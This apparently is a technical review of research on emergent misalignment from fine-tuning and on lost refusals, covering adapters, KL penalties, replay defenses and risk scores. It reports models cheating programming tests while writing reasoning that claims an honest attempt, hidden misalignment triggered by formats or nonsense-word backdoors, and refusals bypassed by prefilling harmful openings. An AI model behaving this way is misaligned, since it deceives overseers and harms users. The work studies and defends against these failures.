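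Very small adapters are enough to cause broad misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-one LoRA adapters on only 9 layers. The same group also produced it with a single rank-one adapter.

A rank-one adapter adds s·baᵀ to a weight matrix, where a and b are single vectors and s is a fixed scale. For an input x, this changes the matrix's output by

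s (a·x) b

The adapter always changes the matrix's output along b, and the input affects only the size and sign of the change. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter has 10,240 trainable parameters, compared with about 26 million in the matrix itself. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require a separate change for each kind of question.

A rank-one update can still move the model a long distance. The update's Euclidean length is |s| × ‖a‖ × ‖b‖, so making b ten times longer makes the update ten times longer without changing its rank. A rank-one update also has the largest spectral norm possible for its Euclidean length, because it puts all its length into one direction. Every later layer then processes the change, which can further increase its effect on the outputs.

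### Training a model to misbehave in one domain

Soligo and colleagues wanted to know why models fine-tuned on bad medical advice become broadly misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of such advice, a model gave misaligned answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. They then tried to train a model to give misaligned answers only to medical questions.

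Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Models still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the dataset was bad medical advice. When the bad advice was diluted 1 to 12, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Soligo and colleagues succeeded in training models to give bad medical advice without broad misalignment by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model in other domains. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a similar question about another subject, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimized the usual loss on the bad medical advice plus the KL divergence on these other examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general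 test questions.

Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight update. The penalty had kept the broad behavior too weak to appear in tests, so the researchers used stronger penalties for the rest of the analysis.

They compared a broad and a narrow version of each of three kinds of update, all in layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a rank-one adapter, a rank-32 adapter, and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations.

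To measure efficiency, they multiplied each finished update by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each length. The narrow updates typically had to be longer than the broad one to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad update's lowest. When the broad update is shorter at its lowest loss, an even shorter version of it can fit the data as well as the narrow update does at its best, because the broad update's loss falls continuously from the same starting value. Shortening the update would probably also reduce misalignment, so this doesn't establish how badly the model would behave at that length.

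They measured stability by replacing each update x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the new update has the same length but a different direction. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original update remains and noise replaces the rest. The training loss rose faster for the narrow version in all three comparisons.

Finally, they continued training the narrowly misaligned models on the medical data without the KL penalty. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters went back to broad misalignment. Training a broadly misaligned model with the penalty eventually made its misalignment narrow.

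The broad solution had a lower training loss, which weakens this reversal as evidence about distance. Gradient descent could have moved the model toward that solution regardless of the lengths of the two updates. The reversal does show that a model can lose its narrow behavior soon after a developer stops enforcing it.

### When the closer model generalizes more widely

A shorter update can have wider effects. Suppose an update has two parts, u and v. Each unit of u raises the log-odds of a harmful reply by 4 on every prompt, and each unit of v raises them by 1 on medical prompts only. Fitting the medical data requires a rise of 4, which takes either one unit of u or four units of v. The update that uses u is shorter, but it also makes harmful replies more likely on non-medical prompts.

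| Update | u | v | Weight distance | Rise on medical prompts | Rise on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 0 |
| Broad | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |
| Shortest possible | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 4 | 3.76 |

All three updates fit the data equally well, but the narrow update is about four times as long as the others. A rule that rejected any model more than 2 units from the starting model would reject the harmless narrow model and accept both harmful ones. Tightening the limit to 0.5 would leave the model only partly trained. The shift on other prompts would still be 94% of the shift on medical prompts, in line with the spillover theorem.

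If real models work this way, weight distance could rank equally well-fitted models in the wrong order. The evidence is limited to three pairs of updates to one layer. Soligo and colleagues say they have not validated their measures for prediction and that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis.

The result also doesn't hold for KL divergence. The broad solution was closer to the starting model in weights, but its KL from that model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions. KL would therefore have ranked the two correctly even if measured only on the training domain.

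This fits their finding that a broad update changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than a narrow update of the same length. The model already seems to represent misalignment, so a small update can have a large effect. OpenAI likewise found an internal pattern, which it calls a misaligned persona, that becomes more active when misaligned behavior appears.

Within a single training run, distance and misalignment probably still rise together. Zhang and colleagues, who compared prompt activations in an earlier example, also tracked training loss for several models and datasets. In most cases, broad misalignment grew as the loss fell. A model usually moves away from its starting point as its loss falls, so later checkpoints tend to be both further away and more misaligned. The correlation between weight distance and misalignment could therefore be positive across checkpoints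 from one run, even if it is negative across different solutions with the same loss.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrower solutions by changing how the learning rate rose and fell as they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower loss also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest difference in behavior between such runs shrank as they sampled more replies, which suggests that it was mostly noise. These ordinary schedule changes did not produce the narrow solution that they had obtained with the KL penalty.

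If narrow solutions need a less restricted update than broad ones, restricting the update more tightly should favor broad ones. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested a version of this idea by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512. As the rank rose, loss on new coding examples fell steadily, while misalignment rose to a peak at a rank of about 50 and then fell. Cundy proposes that very small adapters can't learn the task, medium ones learn it by changing the model's general character, and large ones can learn the specific skill.

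The evidence for this explanation is weak. Only about 2% of replies were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Models with a lower loss also answered in code more often, and the judge usually rated those answers incoherent, which could explain part of the decline at high ranks. Misalignment was still statistically significant at the highest ranks, where this explanation predicts little or none. A higher rank lets an update change the weights in more directions but doesn't necessarily make the update larger, so the experiment doesn't test distance directly.

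### The cost of learning a condition

Another explanation for why the narrow solution is harder to learn is that the model must first detect whether a question is about medicine, whereas a broadly misaligned model can always give bad advice. On this view, any behavior, not only misalignment, would be easier to learn everywhere than in one domain.

The usual training loss makes mistakes in detection expensive. Suppose a broad model always gives the target reply a probability of 0.60, for an average loss of −ln 0.60, or 0.51. A narrow model recognizes 95% of the medical questions and gives the target reply a probability of 0.65 on those. On the other 5% it behaves like the aligned starting model and gives it a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is

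0.95 × 0.43 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.75

The narrow model gives the target reply a higher average probability, 0.62, but its loss is nearly 50% higher because of the few questions it fails to recognize.

A language model probably would not miss so many medical questions, since telling subjects apart is one of the easiest things it does. It could also treat unclear questions as medical, which would not raise its training loss because every question in the training set is medical.

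Dubiński and colleagues found that models can learn to limit misalignment largely to certain contexts from quite small amounts of contrasting data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, no more than 0.4% of replies to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without that prompt and 43.3% with it.

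The condition can be less obvious than a difference in format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this data gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the question about being bored on a road trip was changed to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

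These models learned when to be misaligned, but not the narrow behavior that Soligo and colleagues wanted. When they were misaligned, they misbehaved in ways that went well beyond insecure code or poisonous recipes. This suggests that an ordinary narrow dataset leads to broad misalignment partly because nothing in it rewards the model for behaving differently elsewhere.

However, that can't explain why Soligo and colleagues still saw broad misalignment when five sixths of their data was good advice on other subjects. The models were different, and it may be harder to separate good advice from bad by subject than to separate code from conversation. Their steering vector results are also hard to explain as a simple detection problem. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the prompt, so the narrow vector can't itself detect medical prompts. Later layers have to turn its effect into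 bad advice only when the subject is medicine. The narrow vector was less efficient than the broad one even though both had the same number of trainable values.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because if learning a condition requires a larger update, the solution closest to the starting model will be the one without it. They differ in how widely they apply. Repeating the comparison with a harmless behavior, such as answering formally only on medical questions, would help to separate them. If the broad version, answering formally on all questions, again needed a smaller update, the condition would be a likely cause. Otherwise, the explanation would have to involve how models represent misalignment.

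Where misalignment spreads also depends on which situations the model treats as similar. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and trained models on bad replies from one combination at a time. Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task, and changing the subject made less difference. For example, a model trained to be a bad medical tutor was more likely to be a bad sports tutor than a bad summarizer of medical text.

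The easiest solution therefore produces more misbehavior in some contexts than in others. The misbehavior depends on some distinctions but mostly not on subject, which a person would probably use to call the dataset narrow. Some prompts also leave little room for harm. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how easily each prompt would allow a coherent misaligned answer, and prompts with higher ratings tended to get misaligned answers more often after fine-tuning.

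### Penalties on the training prompts

If distance from the starting model causes broad misalignment, limiting that distance should prevent it, ideally while still letting the model learn its task. Kaczér and colleagues tested their KL penalty on the training prompts at several strengths besides the 0.1 used for the earlier figures. The table shows misalignment rates for the 7-billion-parameter model.

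| Penalty strength | Medical model, unrelated questions | Medical model, medical questions | Code model, unrelated questions | Code model, coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 1.08% | 52.50% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 0.54% | 50.23% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 0.04% | 7.46% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% | 0.04% | 5.68% |

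At the higher strengths, the penalty removes most of the narrow behavior along with the broad misalignment. But at a strength of 0.03, it cut misalignment on unrelated questions by about half for the medical model and 87% for the code model, while harmful answers in the training domain hardly changed. The penalty therefore does more than slow all learning.

This may be because a broad solution has twice the KL of a narrow one even on medical questions, as in the earlier measurements, so a penalty on those questions discourages the broad solution more. Kaczér and colleagues used different models and data, so this is a guess. The benefit was smaller for legal advice, where the same penalty strength reduced misalignment by 27% on unrelated questions and 14% in-domain. Each result comes from a single training run.

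In the 32-billion-parameter model, a strength of 0.1 reduced misalignment on unrelated questions from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical training, and from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal training. It also reduced misalignment on legal questions from 31.33% to 7.67%.

The penalty that keeps a model from learning to give bad advice can also block useful learning. As described earlier, it kept a model from learning algebra with swapped operators. The starting model's low accuracy can't be the whole reason, because the model also scored 0% on the Faroese questions, yet reached 44.55% with the penalty and 41.60% without it. The difference may be that the Faroese task involves finding an answer in a passage, which the model can already do in other languages, whereas the algebra task requires it to give answers it is confident are wrong.

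Kaczér and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model on school math problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty, to 87.7% with a penalty of 0.1, and to 78.3% with 0.3. With a penalty of 1.0, accuracy fell to 61.3%, below the starting model's.

A KL penalty may also do little to prevent misalignment in reinforcement learning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on programming problems whose tests the models could cheat. They report more misalignment without a penalty, in runs where the model reasoned openly about cheating. But for their 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average misalignment rate was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with one. With the penalty, models also learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt.

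The penalty on internal activations is harder to interpret. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 0.01 to 1.0, and the medical model's misaligned rate on unrelated questions stayed between 20.2% and 21.7%. Its rate on medical questions hardly changed either. A penalty strong enough to keep activations close to their starting values should have interfered with learning, so even the strongest one tested was probably too weak to restrict the model much. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether limiting activation distance would help.

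### Penalties on other prompts

Kaczér and colleagues got better results by adding ordinary training data. Their method, called interleaving, mixes the harmful examples with harmless requests and good replies from a general dataset. An improved version leaves out refusals and selects replies to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does. They also tried replacing the dataset's replies with ones from the starting model. For the 7-billion-parameter medical model, the results were as follows:

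| Defense | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty of 0.1 on training prompts | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 5% random good replies | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| 5% selected good replies | 1.48% | 52.35% |
| 5% replies from the starting model | 4.50% | 54.03% |
| 50% replies from the starting model | 0.62% | 53.27% |

All the versions with extra data reduced broad misalignment and left the narrow behavior intact. The selected replies did about as well as the KL penalty with only 5% extra data. Larger amounts of random replies made the model less coherent. With 50% extra data, 29.57% of its answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 11.21% without any defense.

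Training on the starting model's own replies is closely related to a KL penalty. Let p be the starting model's distribution over replies to a prompt and q the fine-tuned model's. The average training loss on replies drawn from p is

E[−ln q(y)] = E[−ln p(y)] + KL(p, q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model, so reducing the loss means reducing the forward KL on the harmless requests. The method estimates that KL from a limited sample of replies, and it doesn't directly limit how far the model moves on medical questions.

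Other results also show that a penalty on prompts outside the training domain leaves much of the narrow behavior in place. *em-bad_medical-narrow* (cds-jb) describes two Qwen3-14B models trained on the same 7,049 examples of bad medical advice with the same settings, except that one had a KL penalty on good replies to general questions. On eight general questions, 23.8% of replies were misaligned without the penalty and 3.8% with it. When the questions were rewritten to be about medicine, the model trained with the penalty still gave misaligned replies 32.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the starting model.

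A model can therefore move far enough on the training prompts to learn a harmful behavior without showing it on general questions, so large movement on P is not sufficient for broad misalignment. The penalties on other prompts also come close to controlling the outcome directly, since a small enough KL on a set of prompts guarantees little change in behavior there. We should therefore expect them to preserve the answers to general questions, but their success does show that training can reach the narrow solution.

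The protection may not extend to prompts that resemble both the training data and ordinary questions. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained on mixed data looked safe on standard questions because those questions resembled the harmless conversations in the mixture, but the misalignment returned when prompts used the Python format. Training on good conversations after the insecure code reduced this hidden misalignment much more than mixing the data did. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned replies 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

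The 24 unrelated questions that Kaczér and colleagues used would not reveal a condition of this kind unless they happened to resemble the training data. KL measured on general requests could likewise be very small while the model still misbehaves on a financial question that mentions a hospital. A developer would need to include such mixed prompts when measuring KL or judging replies to detect this behavior.

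## Loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo then gave harmful answers to 31.8% of a set of harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama 2 went from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, but training for more epochs did not always do so. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson searched benign datasets for the examples most likely to weaken safety by comparing their gradients and internal representations with those of harmful examples.

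Newer models lose refusals too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, fine-tuned three of them with LoRA on random samples of Alpaca. The table shows the compliance rate on one benchmark, meaning the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. (Papers usually call this the attack success rate.)

| Model | Before | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
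| Llama 3 8B | 12.75% | 36.75% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00% | 26.25% | 61.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.50% | 26.25% | 61.75% |

The three models started within about 3 points of each other, but after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, two of them complied far more often than the third. After 1,000 examples, the third had complied more often than the other two, so someone relying on a short trial run would have wrongly judged it the most likely to lose its refusals. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs for the smaller sample but give a single figure for the larger one, so part of this reversal may be noise.

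A model that refuses every request in tests can still start complying after fine-tuning on benign data. Guo and colleagues trained models until they refused every request on a benchmark, then fine-tuned them on 100 benign examples. Choosing the examples with the least gradient conflict at the start of fine-tuning lowered one model's compliance rate from 83.0% to 54.2%, but every model still complied more than 52% of the time.

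However, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model. Their safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The largest loss was in the base model, which predates instruction training and so isn't a fine-tune of the instruct model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. A version whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower than the instruct model, so the score may not be very sensitive for models this small. A second group, based on Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average loss of safety.

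### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace much of this fragility to safety training mainly affecting the first few words of a reply. The chat version of Llama 2 began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. But when the researchers forced the base model's replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% were harmful. Safety training can therefore succeed on such a test by changing little more than the opening words.

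Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token distributions at each position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. They call this shallow safety alignment. When they supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

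Part of the reason is that people who write example replies for training don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that already opens with refusals also rarely produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. After the opening, the text so far nearly determines what comes next, and a near-certain prediction has a small gradient. For the usual training loss, the gradient on the correct token's score (before conversion to a probability) has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This size is 0.99 for an opening token with a probability of 0.01, but 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99.

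Fine-tuning can reverse a change that affects only a few tokens within a few gradient steps. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The KL divergence from the starting model was largest at the earliest tokens.

Benign data had a similar, weaker effect. More than 600 steps of training on database queries raised the rate to 14.9%, and the same amount on dialogue summaries raised it to 25.5%. After only ten steps, the rates were already 13.6% and 22.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model assigns a high probability to opening its helpful replies with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples start directly with the answer. Training the model to skip these phrases takes large updates at the first tokens, which could also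 disrupt the openings of refusals.

A control experiment by Qi and colleagues supports this explanation. They changed only the learning rate, raising it gradually over the first ten steps. The compliance rate fell from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on dialogue summaries, with no loss in summary quality, and from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on database queries. With the 100 harmful examples, it stayed at about 89%. They did not measure how far the weights moved in any of these runs.

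### How an average KL can hide a lost refusal

Suppose a reply has 325 tokens, the length of one of Llama 2's refusals, and the first token settles whether it is a refusal. The starting model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, model A refuses only half the time but otherwise writes exactly as before. The reverse KL at the first token is

0.50 ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61 nats

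and it is zero at the other 324. Model B refuses as often as before, but has slightly different wording throughout.

| Model | KL at the first token | KL at each later token | Average KL per token | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.61 nats | 0 | 0.0050 nats | 50% |
| B | 0 | 0.0050 nats | 0.0050 nats | 99% |

Models A and B have the same average, although A has become dangerous and B hasn't. Including prompts on which A is unchanged would lower A's average further.

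Plotting KL by position would separate the two models, but which positions matter depends on how a model was trained. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation before it answers or refuses. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions grows during the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. A monitor that measured only the first five tokens could miss most of this divergence.

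### KL on harmful prompts

The obvious remedy is to measure KL on harmful requests instead of training prompts. Zhang and colleagues did this for models trained on different parts of the same benign dataset. They ranked the examples by how strongly each was expected to push the model's internal activations toward compliance, then trained on either the 1,000 highest-ranked (high-risk) or the 1,000 lowest-ranked (low-risk) examples. When they trained Llama 3 on Alpaca, the high-risk examples raised compliance on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 5.86% to 39.66%, and the low-risk examples lowered it to 0.34%. Measured by KL on HEx-PHI, the low-risk models stayed very close to the starting model, while the high-risk models moved much further, especially at the first tokens.

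Part of this association is mathematically necessary. By the data-processing inequality, which is used to prove Pinsker's inequality, a rise from 5.86% to 39.66% in sampled replies requires an average reverse KL of at least 0.49 nats per response on those prompts. Any run that weakens refusals this much must therefore have a large KL on those prompts. But this KL measures a change that has already happened and does not forecast one.

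The KL on harmful prompts also doesn't show whether the change was for the better. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to be safer, and the trained models have a high KL from the starting model on safety prompts throughout the reply, but a low KL on general ones. A developer who saw only the KL on harmful prompts could mistake this improvement for damage.

Measuring KL from the unaligned base model instead of the original chat model reverses its meaning. *SafeCOMM* (2025) measures it this way for chat models fine-tuned on telecommunications data, using unsafe questions about telecoms. A larger KL is then a good sign, because it suggests that the model has kept more of its safety training. All three telecom models differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens. The one that differed most had the smallest training set, which probably left it closer to the safe chat model.

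### Risk scores from parameter movement

Predicting the loss of refusals requires a measurement taken before it happens. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the direction in which each training example would move the weights. They first trained a model on harmful replies and used the change in its weights as a "danger" direction. They obtained a "safety" direction by training on preferences for safe replies.

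Next they followed Qwen3-8B through ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A separate model rated the replies (higher is safer). The rating fell only from 5.0 to 4.0 while the movement grew from 0 to about 6, then dropped below 1.0 even though the movement had slowed. The same amount of movement lowered the rating far more late in training than early on, as one would expect near the edge of a safety basin. Llama 2 showed the same two stages, but Llama 3.1 declined more evenly when trained on Alpaca.

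To score a single example, Wang and colleagues compute the weight change from one gradient step on it. If uₘ is the change in weight matrix m, scaled to length 1, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, also of length 1, then

risk score = Σₘ ( uₘ·dₘ − uₘ·sₘ )

They sorted the examples by score, drew five groups of 1,000 from the highest scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each. The compliance rates for Qwen3-8B and Dolly were as follows.

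| Version of the score | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Danger direction only | 68.4% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Updates not scaled to length 1 | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |

The last row is directly relevant to distance because removing the scaling makes longer updates count for more. The ranking then no longer works, since examples with short replies tend to produce long updates without doing correspondingly more harm. An update's direction is therefore informative here, but its length is misleading. Wang and colleagues did not test a ranking by length alone.

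The full score put all five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, where compliance fell from 28.9% in the highest-risk group to 2.0% in the lowest.

The method's results depend on the weights used to compute the gradients. Wang and colleagues use weights where safety is especially sensitive to movement, and at less sensitive weights the "highest-risk" group reached only 38.4%. Like the Overlap Score, the method also needs examples of the behavior, in this case harmful replies to define the danger direction. It can rank benign data by its risk to refusals, but it might miss kinds of harm that those examples don't include.

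### Penalties and replay

Losing refusals resembles other kinds of forgetting, so it might be preventable with methods from continual learning, the study of training a model on one task after another. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six of these methods. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to be safe, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on school math problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or Python code.

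Two of the methods add a penalty and keep no old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ,safe)²

where Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i and λ sets the strength. This is a Fisher-weighted distance that ignores interactions between weights. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's final internal activations on the new training data.

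Three other methods replay old data, here a store of safety examples equal to 5% of the new dataset. Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps the safe model's output scores on those examples and penalizes any departure from them. A-GEM changes a gradient step only when the step would increase the loss on the stored examples. Refresh Learning trains on the examples again and adds a deliberate unlearning step. The sixth method, MagMax, merges the weights of the safe and fine-tuned models after fine-tuning.

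The table gives compliance rates averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests, and accuracy on two of the new tasks.

| Method | Compliance, math | Compliance, reviews | Compliance, code | Math accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |
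| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 20.1% |

The weight penalty did worst on math, where it left most of the damage in place, and it cut accuracy on code by more than half. This may be because it uses Fisher values from the safe model, which can go out of date within a hundred examples.

All three replay methods kept compliance below 2%. DER penalizes a function-space distance measured on harmful requests, so it comes close to controlling the outcome directly. The tests used different harmful requests from the stored ones, though, so the protection extended to new prompts. DER also seems to need few stored examples. On a math dataset with 10% harmful examples, it held compliance to 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50.

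LwF preserved most refusals without using any harmful requests, which makes it the more interesting method for anyone who can measure distance only on the training prompts. However, on each of the three tasks, Alssum and colleagues report identical LwF compliance rates for clean data and for data with 10% harmful examples, which could be a copying error. With 20% harmful examples in the math data, compliance rose to 55.6% with LwF, compared with 3.5% with DER.

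Replay can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On the math data with 10% harmful examples, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% for LwF. Replay also had an advantage in this experiment, because the stored examples came from the same dataset that had taught the model to refuse. Results were weaker when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had aligned by other means. Adding 500 safety examples lowered the compliance rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

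A penalty on training prompts may work better if it is strongest on the first few output tokens. In their work on shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues limited how far output probabilities could move from the starting model's, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly afterwards. They also raised the learning rate gradually. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's compliance rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A weak limit on every token left it at 86.2%. A strong limit on every token reduced it to 0.5%, but a model trained on math with that limit got only 2.1% of problems right, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The limit added little on the benign dialogue summaries, where compliance was 23.1% with the limit but without the gradual start.

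They also made the starting model itself more robust by training Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, with replies that often began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behavior. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, this model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised compliance to 55.2%.

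### Average and worst-case changes in safety

Almost all the rates so far are averages over a benchmark, which can hide large changes on some prompts. After benign fine-tuning in the 2023 experiments, both models lost more safety on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. The same researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals, plus 100 harmful answers to requests that ended in three nonsense words. The resulting model complied with 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but with 63.3% when the three words were added.

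*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that limiting the average loss of safety cannot rule out large losses on a few prompts. The paper measures the loss on a prompt by how much the log-probability of a safe reply falls. If the average fall is limited to 0.1, the log-probability could still fall by slightly more than 3 on 3% of prompts, making the safe reply about 20 times less likely on each. With no change on the other prompts, the average fall would be only about 0.09. The losses can be larger still if improvements on other prompts offset them, as happens when one compares two average refusal rates. Limits on average KL have the same weakness, since the average can be small even when KL is large on rare prompts.

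Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit how many prompts the model gets worse on. Their training method adjusts each gradient step so that no more than 5% of a set of safety examples should lose more than 0.1 in log-probability. They tested it on data in which half the examples were harmful, a much harsher setting than benign fine-tuning. In the test with Qwen3.5-4B and film reviews, they also had a classifier estimate the probability that each reply was harmful and recorded the 90th percentile of these estimates, which reflects the worst replies.

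| Model | Harmful replies | 90th percentile of estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 0.707 |
| After extra safety training | 35.0% | 0.738 |
| Then ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.890 |
| Then fine-tuning with the limit | 34.0% | 0.726 |

The extra safety training made harmful replies less common while the 90th percentile got slightly worse, so the average and the tail can move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning with the limit kept both close to their previous values. SafeLoRA, an older method that projects the finished update onto a safety-related subspace, did too, with 36.3% harmful replies and a 90th percentile of 0.721. Because SafeLoRA has no limit on individual prompts, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from controlling the tail.

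In Llama 3.1 8B, a limit of this kind preserved harmful behavior that was present before fine-tuning. The extra safety training had raised the model's share of harmful replies from 55.3% to 78.6%, and fine-tuning with the limit left it at 77.6%.

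## Predictors that use behavior, activations or data instead of distance

None of the distances discussed so far can be used to distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one of the same size. Other predictors are more likely to work for this because they use information connected with the harm, such as the fine-tuned model's replies inside the training domain, a direction in its activations associated with bad behavior, or the contents of the dataset.

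### From in-domain to off-domain behavior

Mukherjee and colleagues predict behavior outside the training domain from how often it occurs inside that domain. They fine-tuned five open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3, OLMo 3, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the rest. To teach an unsafe trait, they trained the models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. To teach sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), they used legal or medical conversations. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, and for one model they also varied the amount of data, batch size and number of epochs.

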